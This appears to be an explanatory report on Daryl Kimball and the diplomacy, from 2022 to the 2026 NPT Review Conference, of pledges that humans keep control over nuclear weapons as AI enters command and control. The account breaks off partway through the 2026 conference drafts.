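# Daryl Kimball on AI, human control of nuclear weapons and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

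## The 2022 pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States

Daryl Kimball is the executive director of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington that publishes the journal *Arms Control Today*. Kimball works on the treaties that limit nuclear weapons and, more recently, on the uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems leaders use to control them. In the summer of 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly promised that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They made the promise in a three-page paper for a conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). China and Russia later made statements of their own. Kimball regards such promises as necessary but insufficient, and wants governments to work out through diplomacy what the promises require in practice.

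### The treaty and its meetings

The NPT entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to *How Does the Worsening Security Environment Impact Nuclear Disarmament?*, a briefing by the Washington think tank CSIS. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the five states that the treaty recognises as having them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promised to work towards disarmament. The disarmament promise is in Article VI, which obliges the parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

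Every five years or so, the parties to the treaty hold a Review Conference, after several sessions of a Preparatory Committee in the preceding years. The conference reviews how states have kept the treaty and tries to agree on a final document with further steps. It works by consensus, so one state can block a document that all the others would accept. The rule is useful because any final document has the consent of the nuclear powers, and diplomats still cite the documents of 2000 and 2010 against them. No conference since 2010 has agreed on a final document.

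The five also meet among themselves, in what diplomats call the P5 process. Accounts differ on when it began. Kimball's April 2026 essay, *An Action Agenda for Renewing Action On the NPT's Disarmament Pillar*, gives 2007, while *The P5 meet in Beijing*, by the British ambassador Liddle (2019), gives 2009. In a December 2021 communiqué, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the five wrote that they had established the process twelve years earlier, which also points to 2009. *The Art of the Possible* (Berger and Chalmers, 2014) may explain the difference, since it reports that the five first met in 2007 to discuss transparency and held their first high-level conference in London in September 2009. However, a former British defence secretary, writing for the European Leadership Network (2020), a think tank, claimed to have been the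 first to suggest such a process, in 2008, which fits poorly with a 2007 start. 2009 is the safer date for the process as a standing institution.

Its output has been modest. The five have compiled a glossary of nuclear terms, exchanged briefings on their doctrines and agreed a common form for national reports, though Berger and Chalmers judged the form's headings too general to build much confidence. In recent years mid-level officials have mostly discussed risk reduction, meaning steps that make accidental or intentional nuclear use less likely, according to the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*. Kimball points out that these meetings are not a forum for negotiations. So the five can use their one regular meeting to describe their policies on human control to each other, but they have not so far negotiated over those policies there.

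### What there is to control

"Nuclear command and control" covers a good deal more than a president and a launch code. It is the whole arrangement of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, divides it into five functions:

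- detecting an attack, warning of it and characterising it
- "adaptive" nuclear planning
- conferencing, in which leaders confer and decide
- receiving and executing the President's orders
- managing and directing the forces

AI could be used at any of these points, and at most of them it would not launch anything. For example, it might sort satellite data or draw up a list of options.

*“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet by Kimball's colleagues at the Arms Control Association, takes its definition of the usual terms for human control from a 2012 US Defense Department text on weapons systems. A human is *in* the loop if the weapon cannot engage a target until an operator has selected and authorised it. A human *on* the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can step in to stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the system runs without either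 safeguard. These distinctions are clear enough for a weapon that picks targets, but they fit an early-warning system less well, because it provides information and does not engage targets. An officer who must confirm a warning before it goes up the chain of command is formally in the loop, but if the officer has only the computer's output to go on, it is hard to say what the officer controls.

### How the pledge came about

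In early 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also recommended that Washington discuss AI's effect on crisis stability separately with Russia and China. The Arms Control Association dates the recommendation to January 2021, and the commission published its final report that March.

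All five nuclear-weapon states issued a joint statement on 3 January 2022, the day before a Review Conference had been due to open. The pandemic delayed the conference until August. The statement's best-known line is "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders also restated their Article VI obligation and said that none of their weapons were aimed at any state. Each government said it intended to strengthen its national measures against "unauthorized or unintended use". The statement does not mention AI or keeping humans in charge of decisions, though a machine-triggered launch would presumably count as unintended. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies prints it alongside a reply from the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that presses for disarmament. The coalition welcomed the statement as a signal but rejected any suggestion that the duty to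 disarm depends on a better security climate.

In June 2022 the British government went further on its own. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, it promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems. It also encouraged the other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments.

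France, the United Kingdom and the United States' *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) is a joint working paper for the NPT Review Conference. It is numbered NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70 and dated 29 July 2022, three days before the postponed conference opened in New York. (The "2020" is the year in which the conference should have met.) Kimball (2026), in a footnote to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, remarks delivered in Italy in July 2026, mistakenly describes it as a working paper for the UN First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The paper's masthead and the Association's own factsheet both show that it was for the Review Conference.

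The pledge on human control is the seventh of nine items under risk reduction, between one on the physical safety of the weapons and one on secure communication lines between capitals. The three governments introduced the list as elements that "the Review Conference could endorse", so they were describing their own practice and also proposing language that all parties to the treaty could adopt. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of NPT states, had warned in January that risk reduction without a direct link to elimination feeds "the illusion that we can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely". The three governments conceded in their paper that risk reduction does not replace disarmament, and called it complementary.

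### The sentence, phrase by phrase

France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged in 2022 to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ...". They described this as "consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account they were already doing what they promised.

The three governments pledged to "maintain human control and involvement", two nouns that differ in strength. Control suggests that a person can decide the matter or stop it, while a person can be involved simply by being present and informed. Because the governments joined the nouns with "and", the pledge most naturally means that both are required. But the paper does not define either word or indicate whether a human on the loop, with the power to interrupt, would be enough.

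In the phrase "all actions critical to," the word "all" makes the promise broad and "critical" narrows it. The pledge's scope therefore depends largely on who decides which actions are critical, and the paper leaves that to each government. For example, a program might filter out sensor readings it classes as noise before any officer sees them. One government might call this a critical step in the warning process while another calls it routine data handling, and both could claim to be keeping the pledge.

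**"Informing and executing"** is the most far-reaching part of the pledge. Executing a decision means transmitting and authenticating the order and releasing the weapon. Informing a decision happens earlier and includes much of what the Defense Department lists before the order, from detecting and characterising an attack to preparing options. The commission's 2021 formula covered only the authorisation. If software wrongly reports forty incoming missiles and a president orders retaliation because of it, a human being has still authorised the use of nuclear weapons, so the commission's test is met. Under the three governments' pledge, it also matters whether humans controlled the making of the report. On paper, the pledge therefore applies to the most plausible uses of AI in this field, which are warning and decision support, and goes well beyond banning a machine that launches by itself.

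In the phrase "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", "employment" is the military term for use. The paper does not explain "sovereign", but the word is probably there both to avoid naming an office-holder, since the three states have different constitutions, and to mark the decision as a national one in which no other state or body has a say.

The paper never mentions AI, and the pledge would apply equally to an old-fashioned automatic switch. This is arguably a strength, since the pledge will not go out of date with a particular technology. The lack of any check is harder to defend. The pledge includes no duty to report, no list of functions that must stay free of automation, and no procedure for a state that doubts another's word. Elsewhere in the paper, the three governments call for arms control treaties that are "reciprocal and verifiable", but the human-control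 pledge is neither. However, they presented it as a statement of practice, not a treaty commitment, and verifying how another state's warning software works would be very difficult even with goodwill.

The American version of October 2022 is close to the joint one but somewhat firmer. In the Nuclear Posture Review, the U.S. Department of Defense undertook "in all cases" to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The review uses "in the loop" instead of "control and involvement", and on the 2012 definition "in the loop" would rule out a human who merely supervises. It also explicitly covers the decision to stop using nuclear weapons as well as the decision to start. However, the Department did not define the phrase for nuclear purposes, and in the same document it planned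 to equip its next-generation command and control with "advanced decision support technology". Without a definition, it is unclear whether such technology is compatible with a human in the loop for "informing" the President's decisions.

Both texts address the time leaders have to decide as well as human control. The working paper has a separate item on giving leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis", and the Posture Review uses nearly the same words a few lines before its human-in-the-loop sentence. In the Review, the Department said that the United States can launch while under attack but does not rely on doing so. Time matters to human control because someone with four minutes to judge a computer's warning may have little choice but to accept it.

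### Two absent states and a failed conference

Russia could hardly have signed the working paper. In its opening paragraph, the three governments condemn Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine", which had begun that February, and tell Moscow to give up its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". China's absence is harder to explain, and the three governments gave no reason for it. The U.S. Department of Defense complained that autumn that Beijing had been reluctant to discuss practical steps to reduce strategic risks. That may be part of the answer, but it is one side's account of bilateral talks and has no direct bearing on who drafted the paper. The pledge might have suited all five governments, which had issued a joint statement seven months earlier, but it came from only the three allies.

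The conference ran from 1 to 26 August. Its president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, released a last draft on the Thursday night, and on the final morning many delegations expected to adopt it, according to the Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference*. Russia then objected, and Rosa Hernández and Kimball (2022), in *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, attributed the failure to the dispute over the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Paragraph 34 of the draft expressed "grave concern" about military activity near the plant and Ukraine's loss of control over it. Russia's delegation claimed that many others also had objections and that states were politicising the conference, according to the Arms Control Association's same-day report, *State Parties Fail to Achieve Consensus at The NPT Review Conference* (2022).

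The draft that Russia blocked did not include the human-control pledge among its risk-reduction measures. The NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022) sets out those measures in one long item. Several match what the three governments had proposed: the five nuclear-weapon states would not target other states, would give leaders more time to decide, and would set up communication lines able to survive a crisis. The closest the item comes to human control is a commitment to more dialogue on doctrines, arsenals and the causes of tension, with "the potential implications of emerging technologies" as the last topic.

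The draft's reporting plan might have helped indirectly. The five nuclear-weapon states would have presented national reports on their doctrines and risk-reduction measures twice in every review cycle, and the other parties would have had set time to discuss them. A state worried about automation in command and control could have used that time to ask what Russia or the United States meant by "human control". The plan did not take effect because the draft was not adopted.

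At the conference on 5 August, Kimball and Alicia Sanders-Zakre of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons delivered a joint statement for non-governmental organisations, endorsed by more than thirty people and groups. The Arms Control Association's *The Necessity of a Meaningful Action Plan on Article VI* (2022), as the statement was titled, called for multilateral disarmament talks, a freeze on the arsenals of all five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, and a successor by 2025 to New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range arsenals. Its only request about command and control was that states refrain from cyber intrusions into each other's systems. It did not mention AI, human control or the working paper that the three governments had submitted the week before.

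When the conference failed, Kimball called it a "missed opportunity" to agree on an action plan with "benchmarks and timeframes", according to Lederer's Associated Press report, *Russia blocks final document approval at UN nuclear treaty conference*. In the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Outcome Highlights Deficit in Disarmament Diplomacy, Divisions Between Nuclear Rivals*, he warned of "cracks in the foundation of the treaty" and of deep divisions among the nuclear-armed states. He did not mention the human-control pledge in either comment.

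## 2023 to 2025: attempts to widen the pledge, and Kimball's requests to the preparatory meetings

When the 2022 Review Conference ended without an agreed document, only France, the United Kingdom and the United States had pledged to keep human control of nuclear weapons. Over the next three years, the United States tried to persuade other governments to join them, with some success. States without nuclear weapons then took up the subject at the United Nations, where four of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states voted against their proposal.

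### From The Hague to Seoul

On 16 February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, the US State Department published a political declaration of non-binding guidelines that any state could endorse. The declaration repeated the 2022 nuclear sentence almost word for word, but addressed it to all states. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called the sentence a "cardinal proposal" of the declaration.

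By November the declaration no longer contained the sentence on nuclear weapons. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints the version for which Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsements that month. That version's ten measures cover such matters as legal reviews, testing, bias and the means to switch off a system that misbehaves, and none of them deals with nuclear weapons. The 54 states that had endorsed the declaration by April 2024 therefore promised nothing about nuclear weapons by doing so. Steene, a Pentagon official, had worked on the declaration, but the paper goes through the measures one by one without mentioning the missing sentence. A year after the November version appeared, Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, two of Kimball's colleagues, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond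 a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) that the declaration recommends humans in the loop for all nuclear decision-making, which was true only of the February version.

The State Department also approached China and Russia directly. *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (Torode, 2024) reports that on 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior official in the department's arms control bureau, told reporters that a statement from both countries to match the American, British and French ones would be "very welcome in a P5 context". China's defence ministry did not immediately respond. Washington had already tried to bring AI into the P5 process in March 2023, when it warned the other four members that irresponsible use of AI to inform or support nuclear operations could raise nuclear risks, according to *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira, 2025).

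In September 2024, the next summit on military AI, in Seoul, produced a Blueprint for Action that repeated the 2022 wording almost in full and called it "especially crucial". South Korea later said that 63 states had endorsed the document. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that nearly 100 countries took part, including China, but that China did not sign. Of the five nuclear-weapon states, the Arms Control Association lists only France, the United Kingdom and the United States as endorsers. The summit gave the broad wording many more supporters, most of them states without nuclear weapons, but did not change the division among the five.

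### What Biden and Xi agreed

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that military AI called for prudence. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, wrote that the affirmation echoed the 2022 working paper. The principle is the same, but the Lima wording covers much less.

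In 2022 the three governments had promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision. The wording Biden and Xi agreed in Lima covers only the decision itself, leaving out the actions that inform it, including early warning, and those that execute it. Nothing in the text obliges either government to extend it to early warning, though one could argue that a leader who depends on a machine's account of events does not really control the decision. The Lima wording is closest to the narrow formula that the US commission on AI had proposed in 2021.

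Washington got China's endorsement in exchange for the narrower wording. In November 2023, Saltini (2023) had found in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* that official Chinese sources stressed the human role in weapons decisions in general but did not say whether humans would stay in the loop for critical nuclear decisions. After Lima, China was on record about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to the Lima statement.

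### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command and control. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), as the resolution's title begins, demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until the weapons are eliminated. This is wider than any of the earlier formulas because it covers whole systems, not only critical actions or the decision to fire.

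The Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states "that have not yet done so" to adopt and publish policies affirming that systems containing AI will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked them to explain how they put this into practice and to inform "relevant forums", voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. Kimball later based a reporting proposal on this request. The Assembly also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be developed in settings including "meetings of parties to relevant treaties", a description that fits the NPT's meetings. It put the subject on its agenda for the following year.

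The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had written the 2022 pledge. China abstained, so none of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states supported the resolution.

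Their reasons had little to do with the principle of human control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command and control, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS. China abstained on similar grounds. The resolution does mention benefits, but only for disarmament, its verification and risk reduction. Russia said it was premature for the Assembly to take up the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. That argument would be stronger if those discussions were under way, but in July 2026 the Arms Control Association still knew of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

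The American vote probably had a broader motive. By then Donald Trump had succeeded Biden, and on a companion resolution about military AI in general, the US delegation warned against "a global governance regime", although Washington had voted for a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, saw the vote on the nuclear resolution as part of the same outlook. The wording of the preamble also suggests how blurred the American position had become. The drafters credited the broad wording of 2022 only to France and the United Kingdom, and cited the United States for the narrower sentence it had agreed with China.

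### What Kimball asked for

Kimball worked on both the P5 process and military AI in these years, but largely as separate subjects. On 4 April 2024, a month before Dean's appeal, Kimball and Carol Giacomo, the editor of *Arms Control Today*, interviewed Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state who led Dean's bureau. The magazine published the transcript as *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024). It labels every question "ACT", so readers cannot tell which interviewer asked it.

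The interviewers asked what the P5 process could deliver at the Preparatory Committee that July, given that the five were meeting only at expert level and Russia was in the chair. Stewart took it as a good sign that the talks continued at all under Russia, and said that the United States was pushing for "more substantive results". They also asked why the United States was promoting a political declaration on military AI rather than a binding agreement. Stewart did not rule out a binding one "eventually", but pointed out that governments had no agreed definition of AI and that a treaty might soon be out of date. The interviewers then raised reports that Israel was using an AI system called Lavender to pick targets in Gaza with little human checking. They asked whether this was the automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, that the declaration was supposed to prevent.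 Stewart would not comment on Lavender but agreed that states should guard against the bias. Neither the interviewers nor Stewart mentioned AI in nuclear command and control.

On 23 July 2024 Kimball delivered a joint statement by non-governmental organisations to the Preparatory Committee in Geneva. The Arms Control Association had organised it, and more than 50 organisations and experts endorsed it. In the Arms Control Association's *Breaking the Impasse on Disarmament and Implementing Article VI Obligations* (2024), as the statement was called, the signatories asked the parties to press the five for three things in particular:

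- a "serious high-level dialogue" among them
- a joint commitment, as the result of that dialogue, not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and never to use them first
- a wider version of the 1973 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing nuclear war, in which the two had promised to consult urgently whenever a nuclear conflict threatened

China had proposed a treaty on no first use that February. To show that the United States might discuss the proposal, the signatories quoted a "senior U.S. official" who had said in April that "we would engage". The official was Stewart, speaking in the interview with Kimball and Giacomo.

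Kimball also signed the Arms Control Association's statement for the following year's session, *The Disarmament Deficit and the Risk of a New Arms Race* (2025), which the Association's Shizuka Kuramitsu delivered in New York on 30 April 2025. It urged the five to "raise the level of their discussions" in the P5 process or elsewhere and to negotiate "tangible outcomes". It also repeated the request about the 1973 agreement. The signatories had become more cautious about no first use, which they now gave as an example of what the five could discuss. They asked China to make a more specific proposal and to explain how the policy fitted with its growing arsenal.

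Neither statement contains a request about AI or human control of nuclear weapons. A duty to consult in a crisis would also apply to a crisis that began with faulty software, but the signatories did not make that argument.

The Association did make such requests elsewhere. Two months before Kimball spoke in Geneva, it had sent the UN Secretary-General a paper that goes well beyond the 2022 pledge. The *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) has no named author, so its proposals cannot be attributed to Kimball personally. The Association called existing assurances helpful but insufficient. It wanted the General Assembly to ask all nuclear-armed states to commit to human control, through coordinated action or a binding agreement, and to build "tripwires" into their command systems. These automatic safeguards would block any step towards nuclear use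 or escalation unless a human approved it. The Association also proposed that AI systems directing conventional forces be unable to give instructions to nuclear weapons, and that an expert body study which algorithms nuclear command systems use and whether to bar algorithms from some roles altogether.

On 20 August 2024, the Arms Control Association published an appeal to Americans, *Keep a 'Human in the Loop' on Nuclear Weapons Decisions* (2024). Its August newsletter said that the House of Representatives had put a human-in-the-loop policy into its version of the annual defence bill, and asked readers to write to Congress in support (Arms Control Association, 2024). The House text would have barred federal money for launching nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lack meaningful human control, according to *Why Humans Not AI Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a commentary from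 the Quaker lobbying group FCNL. The provision was weakened in the final act, where Section 1638 is a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Congress thus wrote the part of the 2022 pledge about executing decisions into law fairly clearly, but the part about informing them is covered, if at all, by the general reference to safeguards.

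In their brief that November, Klare and Liang called a human in the loop "a starting point". Their main technical proposal was to keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to transfer output from one to the other. They called this a "firebreak", a word Kimball also uses. For diplomacy, they looked mainly to talks between Washington and Moscow, with China if possible, and did not mention the NPT.

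### Should NPT meetings take up AI?

Lindsay Rand, a researcher at Stanford, noted a "seemingly unanimous" call for more dialogue on AI among delegates in Geneva in July 2024, but she thought the enthusiasm misplaced. In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, she warned that discussing AI could take time away from more urgent nuclear questions or get tangled up in them. Russia had already refused arms control talks because of the war in Ukraine. A state might similarly refuse to discuss AI in its command systems until it received concessions on the missiles that threaten its forces, which would stall progress on both issues. Rand also feared that vague talk about revolutionary risks would feed the arms race it was meant to prevent.

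Rand's alternative was a separate expert forum, modelled on the UN group on autonomous weapons. It would start with narrow technical topics and pass its findings on to the diplomats later. The model is not encouraging, as Rand partly concedes, because that group has never agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. The proposed forum also did not exist. At an event during the 2025 session, Costa Rica's ambassador Maritza Chan-Valverde said that no body "at the UN, or elsewhere" dealt with AI and nuclear weapons as a dedicated subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *PrepCom Side Events Highlight Challenges to NPT*. Keeping AI out of the NPT would therefore have kept it, for the time being, almost entirely out of official multilateral diplomacy on nuclear weapons.

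Heather Williams argued in King's College London's *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (2024) that the NPT risks irrelevance if it does not adapt to new technology. Sanaa Alvira, of a research centre in New Delhi, agreed, and added that the treaty's meetings let states without nuclear weapons formally examine the subject alongside those that have them. But Alvira expected the five nuclear-weapon states to resist any detailed discussion of command and control, and so proposed starting with an easier subject, safeguards, which are the inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons.

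The agency could use AI to pick out the surveillance footage or new buildings that deserve an inspector's attention. In 2021 it had more than 1,300 cameras at nuclear facilities, and its analysts still go through satellite images largely by hand. Alvira reasoned that better inspections should suit all parties, so they could practise talking about AI in this area and move on to harder matters if the political will appeared.

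Alvira saw the plan's main weakness, which is that many states without nuclear weapons do not want to strengthen inspections while disarmament is stalled, and could see the plan as one more task on their side of the bargain. It is also doubtful how much of the practice would apply to early warning. An inspector who gets a false alert from a camera can go and look, but states need an agreement on early warning for cases in which nobody has time to do so, and it concerns systems that the five nuclear-weapon states do not show to anyone.

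Others wanted to go straight to a joint statement on human control by all five nuclear-weapon states. The idea was being discussed by December 2023, when experts from the five states met in Geneva for an unofficial roundtable on nuclear risk. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) describes another roundtable, which the same organisers held in February 2025. In its May 2024 submission, the Arms Control Association called a joint statement "more ambitious but more effective" than separate national ones. It expected little serious opposition to the principle but thought that finding words acceptable to all five would take "deft diplomacy".

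Saltini's State Department-funded research for the European Leadership Network supports both halves of that judgement. Saltini compared official and expert writing from the five and brought together experts from all of them. None of the five considered fully automated nuclear decisions acceptable. All of them saw value in AI for early warning and decision support, but it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by a human in the loop. A joint statement was therefore achievable, but it might have said no more than Biden and Xi did. Saltini wanted the five to go further by setting out their plans for managing AI risks in national reports to NPT meetings, and by keeping the least reliable kinds of AI, including large language models, out of the most sensitive parts of nuclear command until researchers can explain how these systems reach their results. Such reports would at least show where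 the five differ, which a joint statement could easily hide.

### The 2025 session

By the time the Preparatory Committee met in New York on 28 April 2025, many governments thought it should discuss AI and human control of nuclear weapons. Alvira collected their statements. The African Group called for "full and meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. Brazil warned that AI in command and control could destabilise relations between nuclear powers and lead them to expand their arsenals. South Korea wanted the 2026 Review Conference to call on all the nuclear-weapon states to endorse the Seoul wording, and with it the broad pledge of 2022. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of states working for disarmament, submitted the first NPT working paper devoted to emerging technologies.

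Some of this reached the draft recommendations that the session's chair, Harold Agyeman of Ghana, circulated for the Review Conference. An early version included the phrase "meaningful human control". China objected on 8 May that it was "poorly defined" and had no international definition. Russia took the same view of the phrase in a comment on a General Assembly resolution about military AI. The revised draft, which Alvira reprints, would have required the nuclear-weapon states to reaffirm that humans control any decision to use the weapons or their delivery systems. It dropped "meaningful", which left wording close to what Xi had already accepted in Lima, and it left out the broader wording South Korea had requested. Even so, it would have applied to all five nuclear-weapon states, including Russia, and would have been the first recommendation on human control from an NPT meeting.

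The committee never agreed on it. Delegates came close to consensus on a different package, about how to make the review process work better, until disputes broke out on the last day among some of the nuclear-armed states, including China. The impasse ended further work on the recommendations. AI does not appear to have caused the failure, since *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) does not mention AI in its account. The session closed on 9 May with agreement on little more than the date, place and presidency of the Review Conference, which Vietnam would chair in New York from 27 April 2026.

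## The 2026 Review Conference and the loss of the human-control text

The eleventh Review Conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated five drafts of a final document. Only the first three called for human control over nuclear weapons or over decisions to use them. The conference adopted none of the drafts, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme.

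### What Kimball wanted

Kimball's essay *An Action Agenda*, published as the conference opened, is mostly about the size of arsenals. New START had expired on 5 February. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two countries reached no such understanding before the treaty expired.

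Kimball wanted the two presidents to respect the old limits anyway and to open talks on a new agreement. That would put them in a stronger position to ask China, France and the United Kingdom to freeze their strategic launchers (missile launchers and bombers for long-range nuclear weapons) at current numbers. Kimball counted fewer than 800 launchers each for Russia and the United States, an estimated 550 for China, including empty silos, and about 96 for France and the United Kingdom together. Kimball argued that a freeze would leave every state able to deter a nuclear attack and that governments could verify it from a distance with their own intelligence.

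AI comes near the end of this sequence. Kimball expected such restraint to make several other negotiations easier, including those on missile defence, shorter-range weapons and "joint steps to mitigate the risks of AI integration in nuclear command and control". He did not describe the steps. This order is defensible because governments that are adding missiles against each other are unlikely to talk frankly about their warning software. The drawback is that progress on AI then depends on the hardest part of arms control, and Washington and Moscow had no talks under way or planned. The Arms Control Association has also put AI before the freeze. In a text with the same launcher figures, it suggested that the five nuclear-weapon states could begin negotiating a "binding declaration" on human control, and it treated the freeze as one of several "even more ambitious" ideas.

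US officials often mentioned the P5 process as a place for multilateral talks. Kimball thought it was not up to that because it had been reduced to "expert-level" discussions. He did not object to reviving it as a negotiating forum, but he wanted the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and with China at the same time. A five-way negotiation among states with such different forces could easily produce nothing, and Chinese officials had indicated they might discuss strategic risks with Washington alone, but not in three-way talks with Moscow.

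Kimball also signed *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a joint statement to the conference that the Arms Control Association coordinated. Nearly 60 people endorsed it, including several former US officials, and it was the largest joint appeal Kimball signed for the conference. The signatories asked all five nuclear-weapon states to freeze their launchers, without waiting for Washington and Moscow to go first. They also wanted good-faith negotiations to start by the end of 2026 and the states holding up the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests to ratify it before 2030. Many governments supported the paragraph on human control that appeared in the first draft, but the joint statement, like those of 2024 and 2025, contains no request about AI or human control.

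### What the five had declared

By then, each of the five nuclear-weapon states had said in some form that humans control its nuclear weapons. Three of them said so again in their national reports to the conference. The Arms Control Association quotes these reports in its factsheet on the human in the loop.

The United States promised to keep a human in the loop in every case, both when the President is being informed about starting or stopping the use of nuclear weapons and when the military carries out the President's decisions. The Trump administration thus kept the Biden policy, five months after voting against the General Assembly's resolution on the subject. But it dropped the words "all actions critical to", which the 2022 version had used before "informing and executing" a decision. The new sentence could be read as broader, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or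 as looser, because a single human somewhere in the process of informing the President might satisfy it.

France recalled the joint pledge of August 2022 in a section headed "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use". Russia declared, in the Association's machine translation, that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. This is the only Russian statement in the factsheet that deals specifically with nuclear weapons. It is vague about warning and decision support, and a "decisive role" for human judgement could mean much less than human control of every critical step.

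The Association last reviewed the factsheet in July 2026 but quotes only earlier texts for China and the United Kingdom. The Chinese government wrote in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. The British entries are the 2022 national strategy, the joint pledge of the same year and the 2024 Seoul document. So the United Kingdom was still committed to the broad wording, and China's newest text was at least as broad as the one Xi had accepted in Lima, though less specific about nuclear use.

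### Five drafts

Viet circulated the first version, known as the zero draft, on 6 May, unusually early for such a conference. In it the parties would have called for human control over nuclear weapons to be maintained effectively "at all times". According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the draft also covered measures against interference in command and control and against "the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces". Such entanglement arises when, for example, the same satellite serves both kinds of force, so that an attack on it could look like the start of a nuclear strike. The paragraph did not yet mention AI.

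Many states supported the language on human control. Kimball and his colleague Libby Flatoff reported from New York, in the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), that several delegations found the draft too weak on AI in command and control, and that several also wanted it to require effective human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, lists Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, among the supporters of some version of the text. Cambodia stressed that the decision to use a nuclear weapon cannot be delegated to an automated system.

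Viet included some of this in Rev. 1, the draft of 13 May. Its paragraph 60 covered the risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", as Flatoff and Kimball noted in the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. The fullest text of the paragraph is in *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unsigned online comparison of the drafts. It is not an official record, but it matches the phrases that named observers quoted at the time. In this version the parties would have called for "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" and welcomed the nuclear-weapon states' statements "to this effect".

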